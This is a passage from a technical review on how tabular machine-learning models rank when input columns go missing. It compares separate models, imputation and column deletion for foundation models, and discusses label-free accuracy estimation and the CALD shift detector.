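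The method of handling missing columns can change which kind of model ranks first. The next table shows how much more accuracy each kind loses with estimated values than with separate models, as a percentage of its accuracy in the closed environment.

| Dataset | Single tree | Bagged trees | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit | 23.2 | 26.0 | 3.1 |
| Car | 13.9 | 22.6 | 12.0 |
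| CalHouse | 5.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Priceline | 0.5 | −0.4 | 5.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

(Bagged trees are trained on random resamples of the rows and vote on the answer. The paper's overall averages imply 5.0 for single trees, not 5.4, a small mismatch.)

If bagged trees and logistic regression were equally accurate with separate models, switching to estimated values would leave logistic regression much more accurate than the trees on Credit, but less accurate on Priceline. The test may be harder on trees in general, because a tree was used to choose which columns to remove.

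Training a separate model for each set of columns turns the ranking under feature shift into an ordinary closed-environment ranking on a smaller table. Models that fell in the ranking because they depended on a missing column can then recover. CatBoost fell from 3rd to 18th on the heart dataset mostly for this reason, so it would probably rank much higher if trained without that column.

The drawback is the number of models. A table with eight columns has 256 possible sets of available columns, and training a tree for each took Saar-Tsechansky and Provost more than half an hour, compared with about a minute for eight trees. They therefore suggest storing models only where they help most, according to

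value of a stored model = probability of the pattern × (its accuracy − accuracy with imputation)

If a group of columns is missing 10% of the time and a separate model for those cases raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.85, storing that model adds 0.015 to the expected accuracy. A model that raises accuracy by twice as much for a group missing 1% of the time adds only 0.003.

A version with fewer models trains one for each column, leaving that column out. When several columns are missing, it averages the corresponding models and uses C4.5's method to handle the other missing columns in each. With three columns missing, this improved accuracy by 3.3% on average over a single tree that used estimates for the missing values, while the full set of separate models improved it by 5.3%.

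If the training data have gaps, each separate model can also run short of rows, as *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) warns for clinical prediction. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to train each model on every row that has at least the columns it needs. But a model trained this way can't learn from the fact that a value is missing, for example that patients who missed the stress test tend to be frail. When the training table is complete, every model can use all the rows, so this tradeoff doesn't arise.

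### Estimating the missing values

Estimation keeps a single trained model and adds a second one that predicts the missing values from the remaining columns. In theory, correct multiple imputation nearly preserves the models' ranking from the closed environment, so it should help most where the top-ranked model relies on a column that can be predicted from the other columns. Errors in the estimates can still change the ranking, as they did for trees and logistic regression.

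When several columns are missing, the estimates also have to be consistent with each other. A patient with a very low maximum heart rate is more likely to have angina during exercise, so drawing the two values separately can produce an implausible combination. The imputation tool from TabPFN's developers works column by column, according to *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025). *TabMosaic* (Kim, Hong and Park, 2026) describes a model that instead draws all the missing values of a row together. The model starts from random noise and refines the values in steps, using the rest of the row and other rows of the table as context, without training on that table.

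Kim and colleagues report that TabMosaic ranks first for imputation on 48 datasets against 20 alternatives, and their tests include entirely missing columns. However, the ranking compares only imputation methods, not the models that predict from the filled rows. Their theory assumes that whether a value is missing does not depend on the values themselves, which may not hold for patient data.

Better estimates of missing values don't always improve predictions. *Imputation for prediction* cites a comparison on large health databases in which no method was significantly better than mean imputation with a marker for missing values. But those databases contain many missing values, so the result doesn't apply to models trained on complete rows.

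### Shorter tables for foundation models

With a tabular foundation model, making a separate model for each set of columns takes almost no extra work, because the user can delete the missing column from the labelled rows instead of retraining. If different test rows lack different columns, the user groups the rows by which columns are missing and runs the model once per group.

Leaving a missing column's cells empty differs from removing the column. TabICLv2 fills empty numerical cells with the mean, as Mindful Modeler points out. TabPFN-3 marks missing values, but the marker helps little when every labelled row is complete.

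The evidence that deletion works is indirect, because neither of the two experiments described here removes a column that was complete in training. *JoLT* (2025) gives a language model labelled rows as text and omits missing values from the prompt, which did as well as imputation or better, without retraining. *TIME* (2025) combines TabPFN with an image model on three medical datasets and generally gets higher scores from incomplete tables than from tables with median imputation. On its COVID-19 data, however, the best result is 90.2% with incomplete tables and 89.8% with imputed ones, and the two results come from different table models.

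No published test seems to compare deleting the missing column with filling it with the mean for the same foundation models under feature decrement. If deletion works as well as retraining, these models should rank higher than they do in TabFSBench, because they would lose only the missing information, while their competitors would also be hurt by relying on the missing column. A fair comparison would also let the boosted trees retrain without the column. It would again rank the models in a closed environment, but on a smaller table, where the foundation models' usual strength on small datasets should help them.

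### Predicting shifted scores without targets

A developer with labelled rows can delete columns and measure the model's score directly, so there is little need to predict it another way. A method that works without labels would be useful when the rows change as well, for example if a model moves to a hospital that has different patients and no treadmill, and so no treadmill-test columns.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) propose such a method for neural networks in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Two networks agree on a row if they predict the same class, so the user can measure agreement without knowing the target. Baek and colleagues find that when the networks' closed and shifted accuracies lie on a straight line, the closed and shifted agreement between pairs of networks also lies on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The user can therefore fit the line to agreement and use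 it to estimate a network's shifted accuracy from its closed accuracy.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line predicts that a network with 90% closed accuracy will have 81.4% on the new images, while the line through the true accuracies gives 80.6%. Across the datasets where the method's conditions hold, its average error is at most two percentage points. Where accuracy doesn't follow a line, as on the tumour images in Camelyon17, agreement doesn't either, so the user can tell that the method doesn't apply.

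The conditions are a serious obstacle for tabular models:

- The match between the two lines seems to hold only for neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers lie on the same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement follows a different line. Boosted trees would probably fall outside the method too.
- The evidence comes almost entirely from images. Nobody seems to have tested whether the lines match when columns disappear.
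- A rising line preserves the closed order. Accuracies read off it can show how far the models will fall, but not that two of them will change places.

Missing columns can also make agreement between networks misleading about their accuracy. If 55% of patients are sick and every network predicts disease for everyone when all the columns are missing, any two networks agree on 100% of the rows but are right on only 55%.

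Something similar can happen well before that point if the networks all depend on the same column and make the same mistakes without it. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) reports a related problem in images. When training photographs mostly show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, networks can learn to recognise the setting, and the networks' agreement then systematically overestimates their accuracy on photographs that break the pattern.

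*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a more modest method for TabPFN and TabICL that raises an alarm when a batch of new rows is likely to harm the model's performance. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on a set of familiar labelled rows while changing its original predictions on the new batch. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these aims conflict and the error on the labelled rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the model can change its predictions on them without losing much accuracy on the labelled rows, so the error drops.

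CALD first records this error for batches known to be normal, then raises an alarm if a new batch's error is unusually low. With 99 normal batches and a threshold at the lowest 5%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 6%. On 14 datasets, CALD did at least as well as 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones.

CALD's guarantee of detecting harmful shifts is much weaker than its limit on false alarms. The guarantee covers only extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. The false-alarm limit requires fixed settings, but the main results use learning rates chosen using known shifted data. The 14 datasets mainly represent changes in the inputs or their source, so it is uncertain how well CALD works when columns are missing.

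A CALD alarm doesn't include an accuracy estimate or a comparison with other models. When columns are missing, the system has usually detected the change already, and the developer needs a replacement model that has performed well without those columns.
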